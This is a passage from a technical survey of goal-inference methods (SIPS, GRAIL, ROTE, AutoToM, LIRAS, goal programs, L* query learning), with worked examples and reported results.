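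The planner accounts for most of the method's running time, so observing fewer actions does not make it faster. Even for the fastest type of goal, the method takes over 30 seconds per candidate, so a list of 1,000 would take about nine hours. The results also depend on a close match between agent and observer. Planners generated the observed behaviour, and one of them was the planner that the observer used. Pereira and colleagues also assume that the observer knows which actions the agent prefers.

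### Policies learned from past behaviour

People often have preferences that a planner does not know about. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery shop in the north-east or work in the south-east. They can reach the shop equally quickly by going north or east first, but they like the park to the north. If they set off east, an observer who knows this preference can infer that they are probably going to work, whereas one who assumes only that people take short routes learns little.

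GRAIL learns such habits from demonstrations, each marked with the goal the agent was pursuing. For each listed goal, it trains a policy π that imitates the demonstrations for that goal. It then scores a new trace by how closely each policy's actions match the observed ones:

score(*g*) = −(1/*T*) Σ ‖π(*s*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖²,

where *T* is the number of observed actions and π is the policy for *g*. The goal with the highest score wins. Scoring requires no planning because training has already produced a policy for each goal.

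Elhadad and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two goals and an agent that always took the same one of several shortest routes. Every version of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from 20% of the route. A baseline that learns each goal's policy by reinforcement learning did about as well as guessing, with an F1-score of 0.3 to 0.5. F1 combines the rates of missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

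With six goals, the best method depended on how the agent behaved. Behavioural cloning simply learns which action the demonstrator took in each state. Adversarial imitation trains a policy until a second network cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The F1-scores were:

| Behaviour and share of route seen | Reinforcement learning | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
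| shortest routes, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| shortest routes, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| needless turns, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| needless turns, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

These averages cover only ten recognition tasks each, and some have standard deviations above 0.2. Cloning was by far the fastest to train, at about 5 seconds per goal compared with 300 for the baseline, and it needed seven demonstrations per goal.

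The amount of training grows in proportion to the number of goals, and someone has to provide demonstrations for each. The learned policies also depend only on the current state, so to recognise the drying task, the observer would have to add each candidate's automaton state to the policy's input. Elhadad and colleagues tested only goals about reaching a place.

### An agent that plans a few steps at a time

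Comparing plans fails when the agent makes a mistake it cannot undo. Suppose an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind several locked doors. It uses its only key on the nearest door, when it should first have collected two more keys. No plan can now reach the gem, so the observer has no plan for that goal to compare. The causal model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia attributes failures to bad luck or random lapses, but this agent failed because it did not look far enough ahead.

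*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds this limitation into its model of the agent. The agent draws a random search budget, the number of states it may examine before acting. The budget averages 38 states with the settings the paper uses most.

The agent then searches with a randomised version of A*, a standard algorithm that scores each state by *f*, the cost of reaching it plus the estimated remaining distance to the goal. The agent picks the next state to examine with probability proportional to exp(−*f*/γ). If two states differ in *f* by 1, it picks the better one about 22,000 times as often when γ = 0.1, but only about 7 times as often when γ = 0.5. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan to the last state picked and searches again from there. It also searches again if it reaches a state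 its plan did not cover.

This explains the wasted key. The agent's distance estimate ignores doors, so squares near the gem look promising even if reaching them uses up the key. A short search can stop at one of these squares before finding the dead end.

An exact posterior would require a sum over every sequence of plans the agent might have made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which keeps a limited number of simulated agents, or particles:

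1. Give each particle a goal drawn from the prior, an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether a few particles hold most of the weight. If so, copy heavily weighted particles and drop lightly weighted ones. The algorithm can then also try to change some particles, either by giving them a goal close to the agent's current position or by replanning from around the time they diverged from the observations. An acceptance rule keeps these changes consistent with the posterior.
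3. Move each particle forward one step. If its plan already covers the current state, it follows the plan. Otherwise it runs a new short search.
4. Multiply each weight by the probability of the observation given the particle's simulated state.
5. Add up the weights for each goal and divide by the total to get its probability. Return to step 2 for the next observation.

Step 3 is what reduces the computation. The observer does not need a complete plan for every goal, because the simulated agents don't have one. Most particles require no new planning at a typical step.

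However, the method can lose good hypotheses. With the settings used in the tests, a particle's weight falls by a factor of about 3,000 if its simulated agent is one square away from the real one. A particle with the right goal but a slightly different route therefore loses almost all its weight. The optional changes in step 2 can bring such a goal back, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found them hard to tune. They used these changes for the failed plans but not in the accuracy tests, which used ten particles per goal.

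They compared SIPS with a version of plan comparison and with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes action values for each goal from up to 250,000 sampled states. The plan comparison measures how much longer the cheapest plan that begins with the observed actions is than the cheapest plan overall. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of an imperfect trace, with its average running time per step:

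| World | Goals | States | SIPS | Plan comparison | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.3 s | 100%, 7.7 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
| doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10^5 | 70%, 0.9 s | 83%, 3.1 s | 33%, 133 s |
| spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10^5 | 97%, 4.4 s | 100%, 39 s | 53%, 61 s |
| computer intrusion | 20 | about 10^30 | 80%, 27 s | 100%, 330 s | 5%, 1,040 s |

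Inverse reinforcement learning did no better than chance on the gems and the intrusions because its values had not converged. SIPS was faster than plan comparison in every world, and about 12 times faster on the intrusions. But it was less accurate, even though the traces came from its own agent model with the same settings.

SIPS does have an advantage when plans fail, though most of these worlds do not allow failure. In the maze with the wasted key, it identified the blue gem two steps before the agent used the key and kept that answer afterwards. After the failure, plan comparison went back to giving all three gems equal probability, including one it had already ruled out. In a second maze, SIPS chose the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. These are individual examples and do not provide an accuracy rate.

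In a small pilot study, people judged ten traces, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of inverse reinforcement learning, even though inverse reinforcement learning had access to all the test traces in advance. SIPS also worked reasonably well on plans made by five people, ranking the true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the spelling problems. It did badly when the agent had a very crude estimate of distance, because the agent then behaved so randomly that its actions contained little information about the goal. In the spelling task, SIPS got only 43% right with such an agent, and 37% when the observer assumed the same crude estimate.

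Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name two limitations in how SIPS handles goals. It requires a finite list of possible goals, and it treats all goals as final, with no hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

### Goals suggested by what the agent has done

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* replaces the list of possible goals with a procedure that suggests them. If scoring one goal for one step takes up to *B* search operations, scoring *G* goals for *T* steps takes about *G* × *B* × *T* operations. This is linear in *G*, but *G* may be very large. Blokpoel and colleagues' tractable cases all require a limit on the number of alternatives for each goal, which here is *G*.

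The test is a spelling game in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to form a word. Earlier versions gave the observer a list of 5 to 20 words. In this version, the word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. With 9 to 11 blocks, there were 145 to 807 such words.

The suggestions are based on which subgoals tend to go together. For example, someone who has boiled a kettle may be about to make tea. In the spelling game, the subgoals are partial words, and a simple statistical model of letter sequences completes them. The model usually starts from the tower the agent has just added to. If the agent has instead removed a block, the model may suggest words that need one of the blocks underneath.

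Suppose the agent has stacked "ink", and the letter model suggests "pink". The agent then puts a "t" on top of the "p". The letter model still suggests "pink", but inverse planning lowers that word's weight because an agent who wanted it would not have covered a block it needed. The next round of resampling removes "pink".

At every step, the algorithm adds *N* suggestions to the goals it already has, scores them all and resamples down to *N*. It gives each new goal the weight

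P(goal, plans, states and actions) / *Q*(goal),

where *Q* is the probability of suggesting that goal. Suppose two words explain the evidence equally well, but the letter model suggests one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.05. The rarer suggestion gets ten times the weight, which on average cancels the letter model's bias. This correction does nothing for a word that the model never suggests.

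A hundred people each played 8 of 16 scenarios and typed in as many guesses as they liked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the distribution of their guesses and the model's was 0.33 to 0.36 for suggestion plus inverse planning, 0.31 for exact inference over all the words, and 0.30 to 0.32 for suggestion alone. Two halves of the human group had an overlap of 0.44 with each other. The differences between models were small overall but larger in scenarios designed so that letter patterns suggested a word that was an irrational goal given the agent's actions. In those scenarios, people and the combined model did considerably better than suggestion alone.

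The gain in speed was much larger:

| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| suggestion and inverse planning, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| suggestion and inverse planning, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| suggestion alone, 50 particles | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

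With two particles, the combined method was about 90 times as fast as exact inference. It was also slightly more accurate, but this doesn't show that it improves on Bayes' rule, because the researchers designed the 16 scenarios themselves, and a sampler that favours completions of partial words may suit those scenarios better than the model's prior does. Adding particles mainly made the results vary less between runs.

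### Models built for one situation

In the spelling game, the researchers had already described the world and the agent by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use a language model that can also read images to write these descriptions. Their system, LIRAS, receives instructions in English, a question and a series of pictures. It works in four stages:

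1. The language model turns the instructions into a planning problem with objects, facts and actions.
2. It lists the agent's possible goals, beliefs, rewards and action costs, and specifies what the agent can see.
3. It reads each picture, one grid square at a time, and the program works out which action leads from one picture to the next.
4. An extended version of SIPS computes the probabilities that answer the question.

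Some tests used the same pictures with different rules. In one version of the maze game, a key opens one door of its colour. In another, each door needs two keys, and in a third, a key opens only doors of a different colour. An agent that walks past the only key of some colour may therefore have different likely goals in each. Other tests involved inferring which lunch truck a student prefers, how tiring an astronaut finds different kinds of ground, and what two cooperating players want.

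There is no correct answer, so Ying and colleagues measured the correlation with people's ratings. LIRAS, built on the small model Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched people better than Gemini alone and better than larger models such as OpenAI's o3. Gemini alone sometimes correlated negatively with people's answers. Performance also dropped when Gemini received the completed planning model but had to estimate the probabilities itself, so the inverse planning improved the results.

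LIRAS keeps generating models until one is valid and the whole program runs. A program that runs can still omit a goal or get a rule wrong. Ying and colleagues used one model per problem because they saw little difference in meaning between the models that ran, but their instructions left little room for interpretation.

A second way to build models for particular situations is to write them in a programming language designed for reasoning about minds. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes one called memo. Its basic constructs include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses", which a programmer can nest to model what Alice thinks Bob wants Carol to do. The program runs on graphics processors, which speeds up the calculation.

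A Bayesian network has a fixed set of variables, so adding an agent or another level of beliefs about beliefs requires a new network. In memo, the programmer can express both with the same few constructs. Chandra and colleagues argue that memo is therefore a model of adult theory of mind as well as a tool for writing individual models. They use a reduced version to represent a three-year-old who cannot yet understand false beliefs. memo makes it easier to write and run models of agents who reason about one another, but the agents' possible goals must come from outside the language, as must facts about the world, such as the rules of a game or whether walls are solid.

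### Final states and goals about order

Most of the methods in this section apply to goals about a final state, even when reaching it requires a certain order:

| Method | Where candidate goals come from | Goals tested or supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner | a list | final states |
| Pereira and colleagues | a list | formulas in LTLf or past-time logic |
| GRAIL | a list with demonstrations | reaching a place |
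| SIPS | a list | final states |
| *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* | completions of partial words | final states made of several parts |
| LIRAS | a language model that reads the instructions | final states, with beliefs, rewards and costs |
| memo | the programmer | whatever the programmer writes |

In the spelling game, for example, the agent has to place the bottom block first only because of how towers work. The goal does not exclude any way of building the word. In the maze, the rules of the world also require the agent to pick up a key before opening a door. The drying clause is different because the robot can physically go straight from blue to yellow, and only the goal forbids it.

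Pereira and colleagues' conversion could in principle extend SIPS to such goals, because it produces a final-state goal in the same planning language that SIPS uses. None of these papers tests the combination. The distance estimate would have to take the automaton into account. Otherwise it would rate squares near yellow as promising even for a wet robot, and the simulated robot would often fail to dry off.

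### When the true goal is never suggested

An open-ended method can find the right goal only if its proposal generates that goal in time. Suppose each draw has a 0.01 probability of producing the true goal. With two draws per step, the chance of producing it at least once in ten steps is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. With 50 draws per step, the chance is over 99%. If the probability per draw is only 0.0001, 50 draws per step give a 5% chance over the same ten steps.

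*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* tests a weaker proposal, which picks any tower on the table, favouring those that look like words, without using what the agent has just done. By itself, it gave the true word an average probability of about 0.07, roughly half that of the better proposal. With inverse planning and two particles, the average rose to 0.115, compared with 0.153 for the better proposal. With 50 particles, the averages were 0.160 and 0.176 respectively. Filtering and extra samples can therefore make up for much of the difference, as long as the samples sometimes include the right word.

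In another scenario, the true word was "chump", and the researchers chose the actions to make "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step, and the combined method with two particles did not include it as a candidate until then either. Exact inference gave it a significant probability two steps earlier, despite its low prior. Evidence can overcome a goal's low prior only if the observer is considering that goal.

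As with Shah and colleagues' template, the output does not show that the true goal is missing. LIRAS has the same weakness if the language model leaves the true goal off its list. The problem may be worse for temporal goals, because the spelling game can draw on a dictionary and word frequencies, but no comparable collection of formulas shows which clauses people tend to combine. A planned extension of the spelling-game work would extract statistics about subgoals from language models. DISS does not need prior examples of similar goals, because it uses the surprising parts of a demonstration to suggest a new automaton.

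An observer can sometimes detect that the true goal is missing from the suggested goals by also scoring an agent that acts at random, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia did with "no goal". Suppose the best suggested goal gives each of ten actions a probability of 0.1, while a random choice among four actions gives each 0.25. The trace is then about 9,500 times more likely under the random agent, and the observer should look for more goals. This check would not have helped with "chump", because "jump" and "hump" explained most of the actions well.

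## Goals and agents inferred as code

Code can describe a goal or an agent. The function `achieved`, one of the three notations for the robot's task on the coloured tiles, describes a goal. It takes a complete trace and returns true or false. A program that describes an agent takes the current situation and returns an action:

```
def act(robot):
    target = "brown" if robot.wet else "yellow"
    return step_towards(target)
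```

An observer who infers a goal program still has to plan in order to predict what an agent with that goal would do. An observer who infers an agent program can run the code instead, but the code may reproduce the agent's behaviour without revealing what the behaviour is for.

### Games as goal programs

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) wanted to model goals more complex than reaching a place. They asked each participant to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and to invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. They translated the 98 usable games by hand into a small language adapted from PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

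Every game program has one or more preferences, which describe the events that count, and a scoring rule. It may also have setup instructions and conditions for ending the game. Here is a preference for a throwing game, in a shortened notation:

```
throwInBin, for some ball b and some bin h:
  then
    once   player on the rug, holding b
    hold   b moving, not held
    once   b at rest inside h
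```

The operator `once` refers to a single step, `hold` refers to a stretch of one or more steps, and `then` puts them in order. The player must stand on the rug holding a ball, the ball must then move without the player holding it, and it must come to rest in the bin. LTLf can express the same sequence as F(held ∧ X(flying ∧ (flying U landed))), where "held", "flying" and "landed" each abbreviate one line of the program.

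The scoring rule counts how often a preference holds and combines the counts with arithmetic, so it can award a point for every successful throw, which a formula cannot do. To run a program, Davidson and colleagues convert it into a state machine, modelled on a reward machine, that takes a record of play and outputs the score. They also used these machines to check their translations against what people did in the room. Of the 98 inventors, 86 satisfied at least one component of their own translated game, and 56 satisfied all of them. The others may have tried and failed, or may not have played their game.

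People built their games largely from shared parts. The programs contain 126 different temporal patterns, and the five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the patterns occur only once. A prior fitted to these games would handle the common patterns well, though the next person's game might easily contain one not in the collection.

### From a grammar to plausible goals

A simple prior over programs is a probabilistic grammar, which lists the ways to expand each part of a program and gives each expansion a probability. Davidson and colleagues set these probabilities by counting how often people used each expansion. A program's prior is the product of the probabilities of its expansions, which favours short programs made of common parts. However, the grammar makes each choice without regard to most of the others, so it could produce a game that ends after five throws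 but gives points only for blocks on the desk.

In a test, they drew 6,144,000 programs from the grammar. Only 11 passed a basic coherence check, which requires, for example, that a program use every variable it defines. An observer sampling from this grammar would need over half a million draws, on average, to get one coherent game, and that game would probably be the wrong one.

To find better programs, Davidson and colleagues learned a fitness function *f*. It is a weighted sum of 89 features, such as how typical the program's phrases are, whether its parts refer to the same objects, and whether players have ever satisfied its conditions. For each real game, they made 1,024 corrupted copies by deleting a random part and regrowing it from the grammar. They then chose the weights to minimise

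−ln [exp(*f*(real)) / (exp(*f*(real)) + Σ exp(*f*(corrupted)))].

If a real game has a fitness of 5 and two corrupted copies have 3 and 2, the fraction is 0.84. Raising the real game's fitness or lowering the copies' fitness brings the fraction closer to 1.

An evolutionary search then looks for programs with high fitness. It divides the possible games into 2,000 types, according to the number and kinds of preferences and whether there is a setup. At each step, it takes a stored game, changes part of it or swaps parts with another game, and keeps the result if it is the fittest of its type so far. With the same number of candidates, the search did much better than the grammar alone:

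| Source of programs | Candidates | Types of game found | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| grammar alone | 6,144,000 | 251 of 2,000 | 15.1 |
| evolutionary search | 6,144,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 | 36.3 |

A hundred people rated descriptions of the games on a five-point scale, without knowing whether a person or the search had invented them. Human games averaged 2.81 for how human-like they seemed. The search's games averaged 2.67, not significantly different, when they belonged to a type that people had also invented, and 2.12 when they did not. Only 47 of the 2,000 types contained a human game, so most of the search's output is of the kind that people rated less human-like.

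This search invents goals rather than inferring them. Davidson and colleagues suggest using goal programs as a prior for goal inference, which they call a substantial long-term challenge. The fitness function cannot serve as a prior by itself. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, so fitness has a lower bound that does not depend on a program's length. If the prior were proportional to exp(*f*), infinitely many programs would each have at least some fixed positive weight, and the weights could not add up to 1. The observer would have to combine fitness with the grammar or a penalty on length.

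### A person's goal from six shots

The same group then tested whether goal programs help to identify what someone is trying to do. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer game in which the player launches a ball at bins, boxes, conveyor belts and portals. The player chooses only the power (1% to 100%) and the angle (0° to 359°), which gives 36,000 possible shots.

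The researchers collected data from 107 people and excluded 20 who had made no meaningful attempt to follow the instructions. The other 87 invented 394 goals across five levels, each with a full and a simplified version. For every goal, they wrote a description, assigned points and recorded at least six attempts. For example, one person gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. A language model first translated each goal into a program, and the researchers then checked and corrected the translation.

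The observer's task was to pick the right goal from a list of two to eight goals that people had invented for the same level. The method scores each candidate as follows:

1. Simulate all 36,000 shots and use the goal program to work out how many points each one earns.
2. Normalise the scores and blur them slightly, so that a near miss gets some credit from the successful shots next to it.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential rule.
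4. Multiply the probabilities of the shots that the person took.

The method uses no prior, so it selects the goal with the highest product. Listing all the shots is enough for planning because each attempt is a single decision. A goal that needed three shots in a row would require simulating about 5 × 10^13 sequences.

Davidson and colleagues tested the method on 354 goals, excluding those with too few attempts or fewer than two scoring attempts. It did substantially better than chance at every list length and, with lists of four, on all ten versions of the levels, but they call it far from perfect. The fitted likelihoods help explain its errors. Random play would give each shot an average surprise of ln 36,000, or 10.49. Under the true goal, the average was 9.76 on the goals used to set the method's parameters and 9.61 on 53 others, so the model makes a typical shot only a little over twice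 as likely as random play does. Over six shots, this compounds to a factor of 80 or more, but another goal on the list may reward many of the same shots.

Some people may also have chosen shots to show a range of outcomes, but the model assumes they were trying to score as much as possible. The study tests how well goal programs explain behaviour when the right program is on the list. Davidson and colleagues leave the search for unlisted programs to future work.

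### Programs that choose actions

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that observers often don't need to know a person's goal to predict what that person will do. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can predict the next few seconds without knowing where the person is going, because people follow a familiar script at crossings. Their method, ROTE, searches for such scripts.

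A language model reads a record of what the agent observed and did, then writes up to 30 short Python programs that could have produced it. Each program has internal states, such as "moving right" and "moving left", along with rules for changing state and choosing an action. ROTE weights a program λ by

P(λ | history) ∝ P(λ) × Π P(*a*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ, λ),

where *o*ᵢ is what the agent observed at step *i* and *a*ᵢ is what it did. The programs are supposed to be deterministic, so ROTE adds a small error rate ε. If the program predicts the observed action, that step's probability is 1 − ε. Otherwise it is ε/(|*A*| − 1), where |*A*| is the number of possible actions. To predict the next action, ROTE runs every program and takes a weighted vote.

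Like the particle method for simulated planners, ROTE uses sequential Monte Carlo, which replaces unsuccessful candidates as evidence arrives. ROTE replaces them with new programs from the language model.

An agent program already contains the rule for acting, so the observer does not need to plan. Scoring 30 programs on 20 steps takes 600 short runs of code. A candidate could still call a slow search algorithm, but the language model is instructed to write short code that runs quickly. ROTE is therefore fast in practice, but its speed is not guaranteed.

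The prior P(λ) is also easy to compute, because it is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. This probability tends to fall as the program gets longer. But it is already conditioned on the agent's actions, so using it as a prior counts the same evidence twice. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* divides by the probability of proposing a goal to cancel the bias of its proposal, whereas ROTE multiplies by the probability of proposing a program. ROTE's weights are therefore safer to treat as scores than as exact posterior probabilities.

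### Three programs and four moves

Suppose the robot on the coloured tiles is wet. Brown is two squares to its right and yellow is two squares below it. The robot moves right, right, down and down. There are four possible actions, and ε is 0.15, so the action a program predicts has probability 0.85 and each of the other three has probability 0.05. For simplicity, the priors are given in advance, and programs that head for a tile move vertically before they move horizontally.

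| Program | Prior | Predicted moves | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to yellow | 0.5 | down, down, down, down | 0.5 × 0.05² × 0.85² = 0.0009 | under 1% |
| if wet, go to brown, otherwise go to yellow | 0.2 | right, right, down, down | 0.2 × 0.85⁴ = 0.104 | 40% |
| repeat: two right, two down, two left, two up | 0.3 | right, right, down, down | 0.3 × 0.85⁴ = 0.157 | 60% |

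Four moves are enough to nearly rule out "go to yellow", despite its high prior. They cannot distinguish between the other two programs, which predict the same moves and also predict that the robot will next move left twice, to yellow. More demonstrations from the same starting point would leave the odds between those two programs at 2 to 3.

An observer who only wants to predict the robot on this map does not have to choose between the drying and patrol programs. The choice matters on a map where brown lies two squares to the left, because the drying program would send the robot left while the patrol program would still send it right. A single move to the left would raise the probability of the drying program from 40% to 92%.

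### How well ROTE predicts

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two environments. *Construction* is a 10-by-10 grid with walls, coloured blocks and six actions. Ten hand-written scripts for behaviours such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block to a corner produced 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps each. Ten people also acted out the scripts as they understood them. *Partnr* is a household simulator in which agents run by language models do chores, and the observer predicts which of 19 tools the agent will use next.

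They compared ROTE with behavioural cloning, with a language model that predicts the next action directly, and with AutoToM, an inverse-planning system by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*. ROTE was significantly more accurate than all three in both environments. The table gives the best accuracy for the methods that use a language model, next to what a uniform random guess would achieve:

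| Test | Random guess | Language model alone | AutoToM | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scripted agents, several steps ahead | 17% | 34% | 20% | 52% |
| people, several steps ahead | 17% | 18% | 16% | 33% |
| household agents, next tool | 5% | 33% | 5% | 54% |

On human behaviour, the two alternatives were no better than guessing, so ROTE's lead over them is less impressive than it sounds. All three language models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. With two of them, AutoToM scored exactly zero in every test, which suggests it failed to produce usable answers. These results provide little evidence about how inverse planning would do with a stronger model.

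Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to watch 20 steps of someone's behaviour and predict the next five actions. They report that ROTE matched the participants' accuracy on average. ROTE was better on some repetitive routines, such as moving in an L-shape, but the participants were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The participants had an advantage because they first saw three other trajectories from the same agent.

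For a single prediction, ROTE is slower than cloning or asking the language model directly, because it first has to write and test its programs. Each later prediction only requires running code, while the other language-model methods generate new text every time. Jha and colleagues report that, for long sequences of predictions, ROTE's running time grows orders of magnitude more slowly.

### What an agent program leaves out

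The published examples show that a program may reveal little about a goal. In one, the language model described a patrolling agent as exploring at random. In another, from the household simulator, the program uses the "Explore" tool whenever it is available, and none of its rules refers to a particular chore. Such a program can receive a high weight by predicting common actions.

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they test only predictions of actions, not beliefs or goals. They argue that if a belief is a disposition to act, then inferring an agent's internal states and the rules connecting them amounts to inferring its beliefs. But an agent's dispositions include what it would do in situations the observer has not seen. The drying and patrol programs match on everything in the robot's demonstration but describe agents with different dispositions.

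The best evidence on this point is a transfer test. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, then moved the agent to a different grid. ROTE used its existing programs to predict the next ten actions, without any new evidence about the agent. It was less accurate than on the original grid but still significantly better than all the baselines. These scripts suit the test because a rule like "turn when you reach a wall" applies to any grid with walls. The researchers did not run the test with human behaviour, where the agent's reasons might matter more.

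Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the generated code had to follow the form of a finite-state machine. Strict code did as well as freer code on the scripted agents. Moderate structure worked best for modeling people, and strict structure did significantly worse than open-ended code in the household simulator. They suggest that traditional inverse planning may be better suited to agents who pursue goals without seeing the whole world.

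By contrast, an observer who infers a goal program can keep the goal and plan again when the brown tile moves. The prediction then adapts, but the observer must solve another planning problem. If the robot is patrolling, however, an observer who considers only goals about reaching tiles will attribute a purpose to it that it doesn't have and expect it to stop at the yellow tile.

### A smaller model for each question

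Zhang and colleagues use a language model for a different job. AutoToM answers questions about what someone in a story or video believes, wants or will do next. It keeps the usual structure of inverse planning, in which goals and beliefs lead to actions, but the language model decides which of these variables a particular question needs:

1. Extract the states, actions and statements from the story, in order.
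2. Propose a minimal model that covers only the last time step.
3. Suggest a few possible values for each hidden variable and drop the implausible ones.
4. Estimate each probability in the model, such as that of an action given a goal and a belief, and apply Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, add another variable. If that does not help enough, add an earlier time step.

AutoToM computes a utility, −*H* − *C*, for each model to determine when to stop. *H* is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the possible answers are about equally probable, and *C* is a penalty that grows with the number of hidden variables.

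In one example, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them. She starts to make a bouquet with them, and AutoToM must infer whether she believes they are still fresh. Its first model includes what she saw and believes, but not what she did. It gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so *H* is ln 2, or 0.693. With a penalty of 0.04, the utility is −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and her action. These help because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged roses.

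The utility rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. At a cost of 0.04, a model with two possible answers passes the threshold once one of them reaches a probability of about 64%, even if the language model's estimates are wrong.

With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 82.7%, when researchers chose the variables by hand instead of letting the system choose them. Without the step that drops implausible values, accuracy stayed about the same but the system used 53% more text.

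Blokpoel and colleagues proved that exact goal inference is tractable when there are few goal variables and each has few possible values. AutoToM tries to create these conditions for each question. The proof assumes that the network already contains the right variables, values and probabilities, but AutoToM gets all three from a language model. AutoToM also replaces the planner with the language model's estimate of how likely an action is, which may not match what any planning agent would do.

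### Programs that the language model never writes

Python can express any computable rule for acting, but ROTE searches only the 30 or so programs that the language model writes. No theorem guarantees that one of them is close to the truth. Zhang and colleagues report the same weakness in AutoToM, which sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses or misses a relevant variable.

ROTE's replacement step offers only limited protection against poor programs. With the published settings, ROTE replaces a program only if it predicts none of 20 actions correctly. A program that guessed at random among six actions would get about three right, and ROTE would keep it 97% of the time. In the tests, replacement improved accuracy when ROTE started with few programs, but helped less as the initial set grew. Jha and colleagues infer that the language model's first suggestions are often varied enough.

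The error rate ε also hides missing candidates, because it lets even a poor program give every trace some probability. Comparing the programs with a random agent can reveal a missing program, just as it can reveal a missing goal. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a program must correctly predict at least 12 of 20 observed actions to give them a higher probability than the random agent does. This check would detect that a list has no good program, but it would not flag the patrol program in the robot example, which predicts every move.

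## Goals learned by asking questions

Demonstrations often leave out the trace that would settle what the goal is. For the drying clause, that trace goes straight from blue to yellow, and a competent robot rarely produces it. If somebody knows the goal, the observer can describe the trace to them and ask whether it would count as a success. This question is about the goal itself, so the observer doesn't need a model of the agent, as with labelled traces. In Shehab and colleagues' active method, the observer also asks questions, but about how the agent would act.

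In principle, very few answers are enough. The robot's task has 2^36 (about 69 billion) possible four-state automata, so 36 answers would identify the right one if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a strategy that achieves this. The observer proposes a goal that accepts a trace whenever more than half of the remaining candidates accept it. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher, who answers the questions, gives a trace that it misclassifies. At least half of the remaining candidates misclassify that trace too, so the observer can drop them. But the observer has to keep track of all the remaining candidates. Angluin notes that an explicit list is infeasible in most domains, so a practical method has to find good questions without one.

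### The L* algorithm

L*, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, does this for automata. The teacher answers two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** would this trace count as a success?
- **Equivalence query:** is this automaton the goal? If not, the teacher gives a counterexample, which is a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

The algorithm keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a trace so far, each column represents a possible continuation, and each cell records whether the trace followed by the continuation is a success. If two rows differ in any column, their traces must lead to different states of the automaton, because the same continuation from the same state always gives the same result.

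Reid and Cao (2023), in *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton*, give the steps:

1. Start with the empty trace as the only main row and the empty continuation as the only column.
2. Extend every main row by each possible event and ask about the results. If an extension has a pattern of answers that no main row has, make it a main row.
3. If two main rows have the same answers but the same next event leads to different answers, add a column that shows the difference.
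4. When steps 2 and 3 have nothing left to do, build an automaton with one state for each distinct main row, and ask whether it is the goal.
5. If the teacher gives a counterexample, make it and all its beginnings main rows, then return to step 2.

Suppose the task is to end the trace dry, and the only events are blue and brown. The task automaton has two states, dry and wet. The algorithm first queries the empty trace (success), "blue" (failure) and "brown" (success). No main row has the answer "failure" yet, so "blue" becomes one. The algorithm then queries "blue, blue" (failure) and "blue, brown" (success), which match existing rows. The table now gives two states, and from either one, blue leads to wet and brown leads to dry. This automaton is correct, so the algorithm needs five membership queries and one equivalence query in total.

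The robot's full task, with four states and four colours, shows what the counterexamples do. With short counterexamples, a run could go like this:

| States | Proposed goal | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | reach yellow | red, yellow |
| 3 | reach yellow without touching red or blue first | blue, brown, yellow |
| 4 | the full task | none |

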